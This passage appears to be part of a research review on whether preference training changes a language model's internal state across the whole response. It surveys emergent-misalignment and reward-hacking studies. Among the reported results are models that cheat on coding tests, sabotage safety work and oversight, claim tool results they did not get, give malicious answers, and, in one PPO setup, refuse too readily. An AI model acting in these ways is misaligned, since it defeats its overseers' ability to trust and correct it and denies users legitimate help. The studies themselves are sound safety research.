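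Du and colleagues designed a synthetic benchmark with target features that are known by construction. It could have shown whether their method would detect a new feature if training created one, but they report no results from it. All their causal evidence comes from models with 1.5 billion parameters, because the interventions were inconclusive at 3 and 7 billion. Their findings are a good reason to expect short RLVR runs to reuse existing features, but they don't rule out new ones, and they don't cover preference rewards.

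### Features that only the chat model seems to have

Another method, the crosscoder, compares two models directly. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on both models' activations for the same text. Each feature j has one activation f_j but a separate direction in each model:

h_base ≈ Σ_j f_j · d_j,base + b_base and h_chat ≈ Σ_j f_j · d_j,chat + b_chat.

A feature whose direction in the base model has a length near zero contributes almost nothing to reconstructing that model's activations. When researchers introduced this use of crosscoders in 2024, they therefore treated such features as specific to the chat model. A natural interpretation was that chat training had created them.

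*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that many of these features are also present in the base model. The standard method keeps the number of active features low by adding a penalty for each feature, equal to f_j times the combined length of its two directions. This penalty can produce false chat-only features in two ways.

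A crosscoder can miss a feature that is weak in the base model. In a simplified case, the feature's activation is 1 and its true strength in a model is c. The crosscoder is trained to minimize (c − d)² + λd, where d is the length it assigns to the feature in that model and λ is the weight of the penalty. This gives d = c − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.5, a concept of strength 1 in the chat model gets a length of 0.75, but the same concept at strength 0.2 in the base model gets zero. The concept then looks new in the chat model, even though chat training only strengthened it.

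The crosscoder can also split a concept that both models share into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature, because the penalty is the same either way. Suppose the concept's direction has length 1 in each model. For a single shared feature, the penalty is f · (1 + 1) = 2f. For two separate features, it is f · (1 + 0) + f · (0 + 1), which is also 2f.

To detect these errors, the team took each supposed chat-only feature and calculated the amount of it that best helped reconstruct the base model's activations, then divided this by the corresponding amount for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. They applied the test to a crosscoder trained on the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Of its 3,176 apparent chat-only features, many had ratios in the same range as features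 the crosscoder had identified as shared.

The team then trained a crosscoder that limits how many features can be active and doesn't penalize their lengths. Splitting a shared concept uses two of the limited places instead of one, so training favors keeping it whole. This version labeled fewer features as chat-only, but more of them passed the test.

Some new features remained after the correction, including ones for false information, personal questions to the model, and several kinds of request that lead to a refusal. They also helped account for the difference between the two models' next-token predictions, so they relate to the output as well as the input. These features concern how to treat a request as a whole, and the one for false information is more closely related to response quality than most of what the other studies found.

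Preference training may not have produced the features specific to the chat version of Gemma. That model had also gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which produced far more model-specific features than reinforcement learning did in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* Other features in the comparison responded to the markers between chat turns, and a model could learn such features from any training on conversations.

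What should count as a new feature is also unclear. A base model was trained on many harmful requests and refusals, so it very likely represents both. If chat training adds a single direction for "a harmful request that I should refuse", a crosscoder may correctly list it as chat-only, even though it was built entirely from features the base model already had.

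## Whether a narrow reward changes responses it never scored

If training improves responses through a shared internal state, it should also affect responses to prompts it never used. Suppose training rewards plain explanations, but only in answers about chemistry. If this strengthens a general state for "explain this to a beginner", the model should also explain tax law more plainly, and suppressing that state should undo the improvement in both subjects. If training only makes certain words more likely in answers about chemistry, explanations of tax law should change much less.

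Tomihari found that rewarding a word in one context also raises its probability in unrelated ones, so the contrast isn't perfectly sharp. When the same phrases turn up in new places, either a shared internal state or token-by-token learning could be the cause. A change in unrewarded behavior is better evidence of a shared state when that behavior needs different words from the rewarded behavior.

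Most research on this question concerns bad behavior. In 2025, Betley and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), not reinforcement learning, to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, stresses their control experiment, in which most of the effect disappeared when the training data presented nearly identical code as material for a security course. The code alone therefore can't explain why the bad behavior spread.

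### A reward for bad advice

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether reinforcement learning has the same effect. The researchers trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, and a version of it without safety training on prompts that asked for code or for advice on health, law or car maintenance. A separate model graded each response, rewarding inaccurate answers in some runs and accurate ones in others. As in RLHF, a model produced a numerical reward, but this one followed written instructions and hadn't learned from human comparisons.

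The team then tested the models on 44 other prompts, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Rewarding inaccurate answers caused significant misalignment in many of the domains, and the version without safety training became more misaligned. The models also became less coherent as training went on, so the team used the last checkpoint with less than 5% incoherent answers. About 23% of the test prompts concerned health, so the test partly overlapped with the training topics.

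This result is more informative than the one from SFT because a reward contains no text to copy. A model that imitates bad advice might copy the whole character of whoever wrote it. Wang and colleagues conclude that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

Before answering, some of the trained models described a different character in their written reasoning, such as a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT". This could reflect a shared internal state or a change to only a few tokens, because the original model might well stay in character too if it were given the opening words of a villain role.

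### Good behavior also spreads

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), also at OpenAI, ran a similar test with desirable behavior in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They wrote synthetic conversations covering 15 traits, such as honesty about uncertainty and openness to correction, in 12 domains. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. These conversations replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mixture. They trained the comparison model on the standard mixture alone, with the same amount of compute.

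The model with the added data did better on 44 of 53 evaluations from outside the training set, by 9.1 percentage points on average. Thirty of the gains were statistically significant, and scores fell significantly on three evaluations.

A stricter version limited the added conversations to health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, by 11.3 points on average. On one of these, which measures whether the model avoids cheating on impossible coding tasks, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Careful health advice and honest code share little vocabulary, so a preference for particular words is unlikely to explain the improvement.

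The team also kept the multi-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead. This did not significantly improve results on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the original reward improved seven, so the prompts alone didn't cause the spread.

The trained model refused more often on the alignment evaluations, 23.9% of the time compared with 13.2%. Refusals would be the simplest token-local explanation for its better results, since a few opening words can turn an answer into a refusal. But on prompts that both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

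The gains may come from something broader than good values, such as learning to work more carefully. The multi-domain model also improved from 71.5% to 76.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 23.4% to 30.5% on a software engineering benchmark. Scores on different alignment evaluations also show little sign of a single internal variable for good behavior. Their average correlation across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 was only 0.107, although this was more than chance would produce.

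### Cheating on programming tests

A reward can also encourage bad behavior by accident. In reward hacking, a model exploits a flaw in the scoring to get the reward without doing the task. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, used coding tasks from the company's own training. The models learned about possible hacks from synthetic documents or the prompt, and reinforcement learning then rewarded them for passing tests they could cheat on. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, the models began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting to sabotage safety work, at about the point in training when they learned to cheat.

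In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. In one version, they fine-tuned models on about 70,000 documents describing three hacks, gave them brief instruction tuning, and then rewarded them mainly for passing programming tests. Both Olmo 3 models learned to cheat, but two GPT-OSS models did not. The table shows how often the cheating models misbehaved. The average covers six tests, but the two not listed here added nothing to it.

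| Model and run | Average of six tests | Betley's questions | Alignment questions | Monitor Disruption | Frame Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

Most of the misbehavior in three of the four runs came from a single test, and the rates on Betley's general questions were close to zero. The increase over a control that couldn't cheat was significant for the 32B model but less clear for the 7B model. The documents alone had made the 32B model more misaligned, an effect MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen in their model. When the team combined the documents with hints in the prompt, all the models learned to cheat, but the largest GPT-OSS model became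 less misaligned. A general state for malice should have had more consistent effects.

Wang and colleagues also found limited spread. They tested a model from the o3-mini family that had learned to cheat on about 80% of programming tasks under a weak grader. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but it claimed results from tools it didn't have and sabotaged oversight more often than a version trained with a stricter grader did. Both behaviors resemble cheating more than they resemble wanting to rule the world.

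At least in Anthropic's experiments, how far misbehavior spreads beyond the cheating seems to depend on what the cheating implies about the model. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced this spread by telling the model during training to misbehave, a method called inoculation prompting. This fits the idea that training changes a general state only when the cheating implies something bad about the model. But the model may instead have learned to misbehave only after certain prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind such triggers.

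*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested another way to change the meaning of reward hacking. Llama 3.3 70B was first trained on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behavior, then on coding tasks that it could cheat on. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment.

### Acting on the shared state

The argument also implies that changing the internal state should reverse the spread. Wang and colleagues tested this on versions of GPT-4o that had learned through SFT to give bad advice or write insecure code. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most on the test prompts, then steered the model with each one.

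The strongest feature, "toxic persona", is active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Many of the ten most effective features encode properties of long passages, and the words they respond to have no obvious connection to those properties. The whole-output explanation depends on features like these. But the steered models had learned by imitation, so the experiment doesn't show that the same feature caused misalignment to spread in the reward-trained models.

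Several features were involved. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm did cause factual errors. The general misbehavior could also change separately from the narrow habit of writing insecure code. After training on insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned, 35 training steps on correct health advice lowered its misalignment to 0.5%, but it was still more likely to write insecure code than a model retrained on secure code.

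Before any harmful training, Nadaf looked for the state by running Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same responses twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences in the model's activations gave a small set of directions. Nadaf then trained the model on harmful examples through SFT, with or without those directions.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
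|---|---|
| Harmful training, no intervention | 27.7% |
| Harmful training with random directions removed | 27.5% |
| Harmful training with persona directions removed | 0.0% |
| No harmful training, persona directions added | up to 45.4% |

Removing the directions during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so the experiment didn't isolate the cause of the spread. Removing them after training eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. The state seems to matter more for learning the behavior than for producing it later, although Nadaf notes that the later intervention may just have been weaker. These results all come from one model.

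Narrow training can also leave behavior in other domains unchanged. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that a model can represent the narrow task separately, but the general solution reaches a lower loss and holds up better when perturbed. To get the narrow solution, they added a KL penalty for changing behavior in other domains. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a research update on the project, reports that the resulting models gave bad medical advice but didn't give misaligned answers to general questions on other subjects. The method worked even when the team trained only a steering vector, so a constant vector can have a narrow effect, and unchanged behavior in other domains doesn't rule out a shared internal state.

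### A trace on unrelated text

Narrow training can change a model's activations even where the trained behavior is hardly relevant. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each had learned something narrow, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. The models learned these through fine-tuning on text, not reinforcement learning from human feedback.

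The team gave each model and its original version 10,000 random web texts and, for each of the first five tokens, averaged the difference in their activations across the texts. When they converted these averages into likely words, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words related to the training topic. When they added the average difference during generation, a model trained on false baking facts answered a request for a joke with cake instructions. An AI agent with access to these results identified the general topic of training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

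Both versions of a model read the same text, so different word choices can't explain the shift. When Minder and colleagues replaced this part of the activations with the original model's values, predictions of the training data got worse, but predictions of ordinary text improved in two of the three models tested. The researchers therefore regard the shift as a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by always representing baking.

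Mixing in unrelated text weakened the shift considerably, even with one unrelated example for every ten narrow ones. Ordinary chat training left little or no detectable trace. RLHF usually covers varied prompts, so it may not produce such a strong constant shift. It could still change a state that is active only when the model answers a question, but that change wouldn't show up on random web text.

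### From many prompts to one response

Training can change responses to many prompts without directly influencing every part of each response. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, GPT-4o, after supervised fine-tuning on bad car advice, suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Even if training had changed only the first suggestion, that suggestion could have led the model to the others. The graders in these studies judge complete answers, so their scores can't distinguish the effects of a bad opening from those of an internal state that keeps influencing the response.

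Activations on the prompt are more useful here, since the model computes them before it writes anything. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found moderate to high overlap between the activation shifts that narrow SFT caused on training prompts and on evaluation prompts. Activations from before training also predicted which evaluation prompts would later get misaligned answers. Training therefore changed something that the prompts share, but the result doesn't show how long the change lasts once the response begins.

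Shared wording may account for part of the spread. Nadaf calculated how a single training step would change the model's preference for misaligned answers over aligned ones. Insecure code increased this preference more than the same code with an educational framing, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect they shared. Ordinary chat data increased it even more, so much of the initial movement had nothing to do with bad intent. After full training, the insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and the educational ones 4.5% to 8.0%, so Betley's control result did not recur in this model.

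Deliberately narrow training probably also exaggerates the effect. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples for SFT, misalignment appeared only once bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data. A preference dataset that rewards many different qualities might not change any one internal state as much. This objection applies less to the experiments by Jagadeesh and colleagues, because 95% of their training data was an ordinary mixture and the behavior still spread.

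## Experiments that would tell the two explanations apart

Each of the four experiments below compares a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) checkpoint with the model that preference training produced from it. For DPO, the experiments could use Tülu 3 or another open model family with an SFT checkpoint. Testing RLHF in the strict sense would require a new PPO run from one of those checkpoints. Human raters, or at least a reward model that wasn't used in training, should score the responses, because the trained model may have learned to exploit the reward model it was trained with.

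### Swapping who writes the opening

Each model writes the first 20 tokens of a response to every prompt, and each model then continues both openings. Suppose, as an invented example, that raters give the four kinds of response these average scores out of 100:

| Model that continues | Opening from the SFT model | Opening from the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 30 | 42 |
| Trained model | 51 | 60 |

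Training raised the score by 30 points, from 30 to 60. The trained model's opening alone adds 42 − 30 = 12 points. This gain must come through the text, because the SFT model writes everything after the opening. The trained weights alone add 51 − 30 = 21 points, which come from the computation that continues the response. The two gains add up to 33 points, so the interaction is 30 − 33 = −3. It is negative because the two gains partly overlap. The trained model's opening adds 12 points when the SFT model continues the response, but only 60 − 51 = 9 when the trained model does.

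If training mainly changed the opening words, the SFT model should reach nearly 60 after a trained opening, and the trained model should fall to nearly 30 after an SFT opening. If training changed a state that the model uses throughout the response, the trained model should stay well above 30 even after a long SFT opening. The invented scores look more like the second pattern. But the trained model would also gain 21 points if training had changed many separate token choices later in the response, because it would make those choices after any opening. This experiment tests only the version of the token-local view in which training mainly changes the start of the response.

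Raters may favor a response because of its trained opening, so they should judge only the continuation. A model may also do badly simply because it is continuing another model's text. Using openings to which both models assign high probability would reduce this risk. Estimating the interaction also takes a lot of data. If each of the four averages has a standard error of 1 point and they are independent, the interaction has a standard error of 2, so an interaction of −3 could easily be noise.

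In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) ran part of this design on grade-school math problems with two post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Zhou found the first position where the base and post-trained models disagreed about content, forced one model's token or the other's, let the post-trained model finish, and scored only the text after the forced token. Meta's Instruct model answered 74.9% of cases correctly after its own token and 71.7% after the base model's token. For the final Tülu model, the figures were 80.9% and 78.4%. Changing one token with the weights held fixed therefore changed accuracy by 3.2 and 2.5 points, respectively, but this is the effect of text after all of post-training, not after preference training alone.

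The words in the reasoning also matter in models trained with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) describes replacing a model's reasoning with reasoning of similar length that the same model wrote for another question. The average probability of the original answer fell in every model, so these models weren't just using the reasoning as time for hidden computation.

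### Holding the text fixed and exchanging the stored states

When a transformer processes a token, each layer stores a key and a value for that position in the KV cache. Later positions can get internal information from earlier ones only by attending to these keys and values. Swapping the cache while keeping the text the same therefore isolates the information the model carries forward internally.

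Both models read the same prompt and the same short opening. Each then writes the rest of the response, once from its own cache and once from the other model's. The model that continues has to process the last token itself, because it needs a current state to predict from. Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *KVShareArena*, a benchmark for reusing caches, vary the preceding text and the cache-writing model separately in the same way. They also use a score that carries over to this experiment:

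share recovered = (S_swap − S_floor) / (S_ceiling − S_floor).

Here the floor would be the SFT model with its own cache, and the ceiling would be the trained model with its own.

One experiment is to run the SFT model and the trained model on the same text and swap their caches. If training changed the whole response through something the model computes from the question, the SFT model should improve with the trained model's cache, and the trained model should get worse with the SFT model's. If training changed only token choices, the swap should make little difference. Finding little difference would still be ambiguous, because the trained model might recompute the same helpful state at every position without reading it from the cache.

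Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026), in *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, tested the base and post-trained versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The models read a long list of entries and an instruction to return only the one requested. With its own cache, the base model typically restated the question and scored 0%. With the post-trained model's cache, the base model scored 91.15% on lists of about 2,000 tokens, compared with 98.96% for the post-trained model. At 32,000 tokens, the scores were 35.42% and 55.73%.

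The base model's weights and the text were the same in both conditions, so the post-trained cache must have carried something about how to respond. The whole-output view requires something close to this. But the cache covered both the entries and the instruction, a response counted as correct as long as it began with the right answer, and the two models differ by all of post-training, not just RLHF.

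The team also gave a later version of the model, Flash-0731, its predecessor's cache. When asked which of two bands was still together, Flash-0731 answered "Switchfoot" with its own cache and "Switchfoot is still together" with the older one. On the HotpotQA benchmark, 24% of response pairs started with the same token and diverged later. Cached states can therefore influence length and stopping even when responses start the same way, although the states here came from an older version of the model.

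Other work confirms that a model's cache can hold information that its text does not. The model in *MEMENTO* (2026) writes summaries of its reasoning and then loses access to the reasoning. When the researchers kept the summaries but recomputed their keys and values without the original reasoning, accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. In *KV-streams for Efficient Compaction in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reinforcement learning alone taught a model to carry information through its cache after the text containing it was gone. A reward can therefore train a model to use its cache this way, at least when the task requires it.

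The main danger is that a cache from another model doesn't fit, in which case a loss in the trained model would not be evidence about preferences. *DroidSpeak* (2024) reports that accuracy drops sharply when one model reuses the whole cache of a related model, and that only a few layers are responsible. A useful control is a cache from a third model, fine-tuned from the same checkpoint on unrelated data until its weights have moved equally far. If that cache causes as large a loss, the mismatch is the cause.

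Averages can also hide individual gains and losses. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) describes both when caches are exchanged between related models. In one of Tao and colleagues' tests, the older cache corrected 24 wrong answers but made 13 of 49 right answers wrong, a net gain of 11 from 37 changes. On ordinary web documents, exchanging caches changed next-token predictions only slightly at every length tested, perhaps because nearby words already determine most of them. Preference prompts, which can be answered in different ways, are therefore a better test than such documents.

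### Patching activations between models

Activation patching replaces part of a model's internal state during a run and measures how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If an activation from the first run makes the model complete the second prompt with "Paris", that activation is enough to change the answer. Patching between models runs both models on the same text and puts the trained model's activations into the SFT model's run. The cache exchange is a special case that does not patch the current position.

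A patch at the current position near the last layer provides little evidence, because the activation there already contains the choice of next token. Even in earlier layers, a successful patch doesn't locate the change that training made. As *Weight Patching* (2026) explains, activation patching finds where information takes effect during a run, but the weights that produce it may lie elsewhere. When Tao and colleagues swapped only the cache at layer 37, the relative change in that layer's attention output was 0.019, compared with 0.473 when they swapped the state arriving from earlier layers. An experiment that swapped only late caches would have missed most of the effect.

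Zhou's main experiment deals with this by crossing early and late layers. Let U be the state that the early layers produce, L the late layers that process it, and Y the post-trained model's preferred token's logit minus the base model's. The interaction is

C = [Y(U_post, L_post) − Y(U_post, L_base)] − [Y(U_base, L_post) − Y(U_base, L_base)].

C is positive if the trained late layers work better on the state that the trained early layers prepare. Averaged over five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, replacing the base model's late layers with the tuned model's added 0.76 logits on the base model's state and 2.44 on the tuned model's, so C was 1.68. Aligning the two models' activation spaces with a rotation barely changed the result, so a simple mismatch between the spaces is an unlikely explanation. For Tülu, C was positive after SFT, larger in the later stages and 2.20 at the end.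 This is consistent with preference training making the late layers depend more on the early ones, but the released checkpoints differ in too many ways to prove it.

A change in the late layers can also be self-contained. In OpenMath2, a mathematics model trained from the same Llama base, the late layers added 3.43 logits even when given the base model's state. Zhou also trained pairs of models to give identical responses. In each pair, one model learned to recognize the desired format from an ordinary instruction and the other from a made-up code. C was higher for the model trained with the code, by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama 3.1 8B. So two models can learn the same responses but use their layers differently, and comparing their text alone might never reveal the difference.

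A positive C shows that the choice of one token depends on earlier computation that training altered. Each position could depend on a different alteration, so this result does not establish a whole-output change. To support the whole-output view, one patch, or one direction within it, would have to improve token choices at many positions across the response.

The experiment closest to human preferences is also the weakest. In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) patched activations from a tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct into its base model on 80 of Anthropic's preference pairs. The method and results closely resemble those of the forum post on middle layers, so the two probably aren't independent evidence. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the tuned model was trained with SFT or DPO. Patching in the tuned model's activations on preferred responses helped, and patching in those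 on rejected responses hurt, but this could be only because the activations contained information about the text. A cleaner version would patch only activations from the prompt.

### A constant vector, an opening vector and an adapter

The third experiment freezes the SFT model and trains three small additions to it on the same preference reward. For an activation h at a given layer, they are:

- a constant vector, which gives h + s at every token of the response;
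- an opening vector, which gives h + s on the first five tokens and leaves h alone afterwards;
- an adapter, which gives h + (u · h)w, so that the amount added along w depends on the text.

An adapter of this kind has twice as many trainable parameters as a vector, so the comparison should put vectors at every layer and adapters at every second layer. In a model with 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, each set then has 131,072 parameters, and a difference in size can't explain a difference in results. The comparison should also hold the KL divergence from the SFT model equal, because either set can score higher just by changing the model more.

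If the whole-output view is right, the constant vector should recover most of the preference gain, the opening vector much less, and the adapter little more than the constant vector. If training changed only the opening, the opening vector should do about as well as the constant one. If training made many separate changes that depend on context, the adapter should recover clearly more of the gain than either vector.

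The adapter could also outperform the constant vector because a shared state acts only at certain positions, which would favor the whole-output view. The constant vector could succeed without supporting that view, because a vector added after the last layer can work mostly by changing one word, as in the mathematics experiments. Training vectors at different depths, one layer at a time, would help to tell these cases apart.

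A subtler problem is that the opening vector changes the first five tokens' keys and values as well as the words, and later positions can attend to both. A recomputation like the one in *MEMENTO* could separate the two effects. The experimenter would keep the five words, remove the vector, recompute the words' keys and values, and let the SFT model continue. If the gain remains, it came from the words. The vector should also be applied from the start of the response rather than the prompt, because the first few positions of an input often have unusually large activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* leaves out the first three positions when calculating how strongly to scale its vectors.

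*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a related result for ordinary fine-tuning rather than preference training. Replacing a base model's activations along 16 directions with those of the fine-tuned model gave about 91% to 94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. Because the replacement values varied by input, the result shows that changes along a few directions were enough to recover most of the performance, but not that adding a constant vector would be.

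### Changing what the reward depends on

The toy model suggested that the structure of the reward decides which kind of change training favors. To test this in a real model, researchers could train the same SFT checkpoint three more times. One run rewards a response for containing the word "because". Another rewards how easy the complete response is to read. The last pays the readability reward in installments, one per token:

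r_t = R(x, y_≤t) − R(x, y_<t).

Suppose the reward model gives a score of 0.2 before the response starts, then 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 after its three tokens. Rewarding each token by the change in score gives 0.3, −0.1 and 0.5, which add up to 0.7, the final score minus the starting one. The starting score depends only on the prompt, so this method ranks responses to the same prompt in the same order as rewarding the whole response with its final score.

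They even produce the same average update in the basic policy gradient. The rewards still to come at position t add up to R(x, y) − R(x, y_<t). The choice of token t doesn't affect the subtracted term, so, like the baseline b, it cancels on average. The updates differ only in their noise, although PPO's approximations can introduce other differences.

Researchers would then run the opening swap, cache exchange and vector comparison on all of these models and on the preference-trained model. The preference-trained model should resemble the readability models if the whole-output view is right, and the "because" model if the token-local view is right. If the two readability models differ from each other, the timing of the reward matters as well as its content.

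This comparison works only if the two simple rewards produce different kinds of change, and they may not. A plain opening might make the whole response readable, and a reward for "because" makes the word more likely in unrelated contexts too. Reward models learn from complete responses, so their scores for half a sentence may be mostly noise.

### What training with finer rewards has shown

Several teams have trained on finer rewards, mostly to improve results rather than to find out what changes inside the model. *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) used the installment formula above. This worked better than a single final reward on question answering with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, under both PPO and another policy gradient algorithm, though the gain was smaller with the second algorithm.

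*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) instead divides the final score among tokens according to the reward model's attention to each token. Chan, Sun and colleagues report faster and more stable training, but this method did worse than ordinary PPO in the question-answering tests for *RED*. The *RED* team suspects that attention is a poor measure of a token's contribution.

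Another possible reason is that the attention shares and the score both depend on the complete response, so an early token's reward partly reflects later words. PPO credits each token only with rewards from its own position onwards, so later words get no credit for their effect on earlier rewards. As with the split by Koo and colleagues, both methods leave the best possible model unchanged but can change the course of training. For the experiment above, each token's reward should depend only on the text up to that token.

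Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, ran the experiment closest to the comparison between the two readability runs. Their reward model rewrites a response into a better one, and each token of the original gets a positive or negative score depending on whether it agrees with the rewrite. They gave the same scores as reward either token by token or as one sum.

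| Model | Payment | Summaries: wins against SFT | Safety: wins against SFT | Helpfulness score after safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | One sum | 80% | 71% | −9.16 |
| Gemma 2B | Per token | 83% | 88% | −4.14 |
| Llama 2 7B | One sum | 78% | 64% | −8.22 |
| Llama 2 7B | Per token | 81% | 81% | −4.03 |

The timing of rewards made little difference for summaries but a large difference for safety. Before safety training, the helpfulness scores were −3.45 and −2.65. Rewarding each token preserved most of the models' helpfulness, while giving a single reward for the whole response didn't. PPO with an ordinary reward model, which also gives one score, made the models refuse too readily. This is some evidence against the view that a response-level score naturally favors response-level improvement, since a refusal can depend on a few opening words. However, the reported spreads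 are wide, and the team didn't examine the models' activations.

Rewarding units longer than a token avoids some of the noise. In *Adaptive Segment-level Reward*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that token-level rewards often had 10 to 100 times the variance of rewards for a whole response. They split responses at points where the token reward jumped, and trained only on segments whose reward had the same sign as the whole response's. This raised win rates by about 10% and benchmark results by 1.3% on average. The method also discards part of the reward, so the results don't isolate the effect of reward timing.

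In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, ranking the methods by final reward gives exactly the same order as ranking them by how far they moved the model from the reference model. Some of the gain from finer-grained credit assignment may therefore come from changing the model more, rather than from changing it in a better direction.

### The predictions together

| Experiment | If a shared internal state produces the gain | If separate token changes produce the gain | What would leave the result ambiguous |
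|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the opening | The trained model keeps much of its gain after an SFT opening | The opening carries the gain, if the changes are at the start | Changed token choices later in the response; unfamiliar text |
| Exchange the cache, same text | The trained cache improves the SFT model | Little effect | Mismatched caches; a state recomputed at every position |
| Train small additions | A constant vector recovers most of the gain | An opening vector does as well, or an adapter does clearly better | A shared state that acts selectively; a vector that only promotes words |
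| Vary the reward | The preference-trained model resembles the readability models | It resembles the "because" model | Simple rewards that don't produce the expected kinds of change |

Some combinations of results would distinguish the explanations better than any single row. Suppose the trained model keeps its gain after an SFT opening, but exchanging caches has no effect. If a constant vector in the middle layers also recovers the gain, and does more than promote particular words, the model is probably recomputing a shared state at each position. If only the adapter recovers the gain, separate changes throughout the response become more likely, although a selective shared state remains possible. Researchers could test between these two by removing the adapter's direction w at half of the positions where it acts, while holding the text fixed. Separate changes at the other positions should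 survive, but a state that those positions read from earlier ones should weaken.
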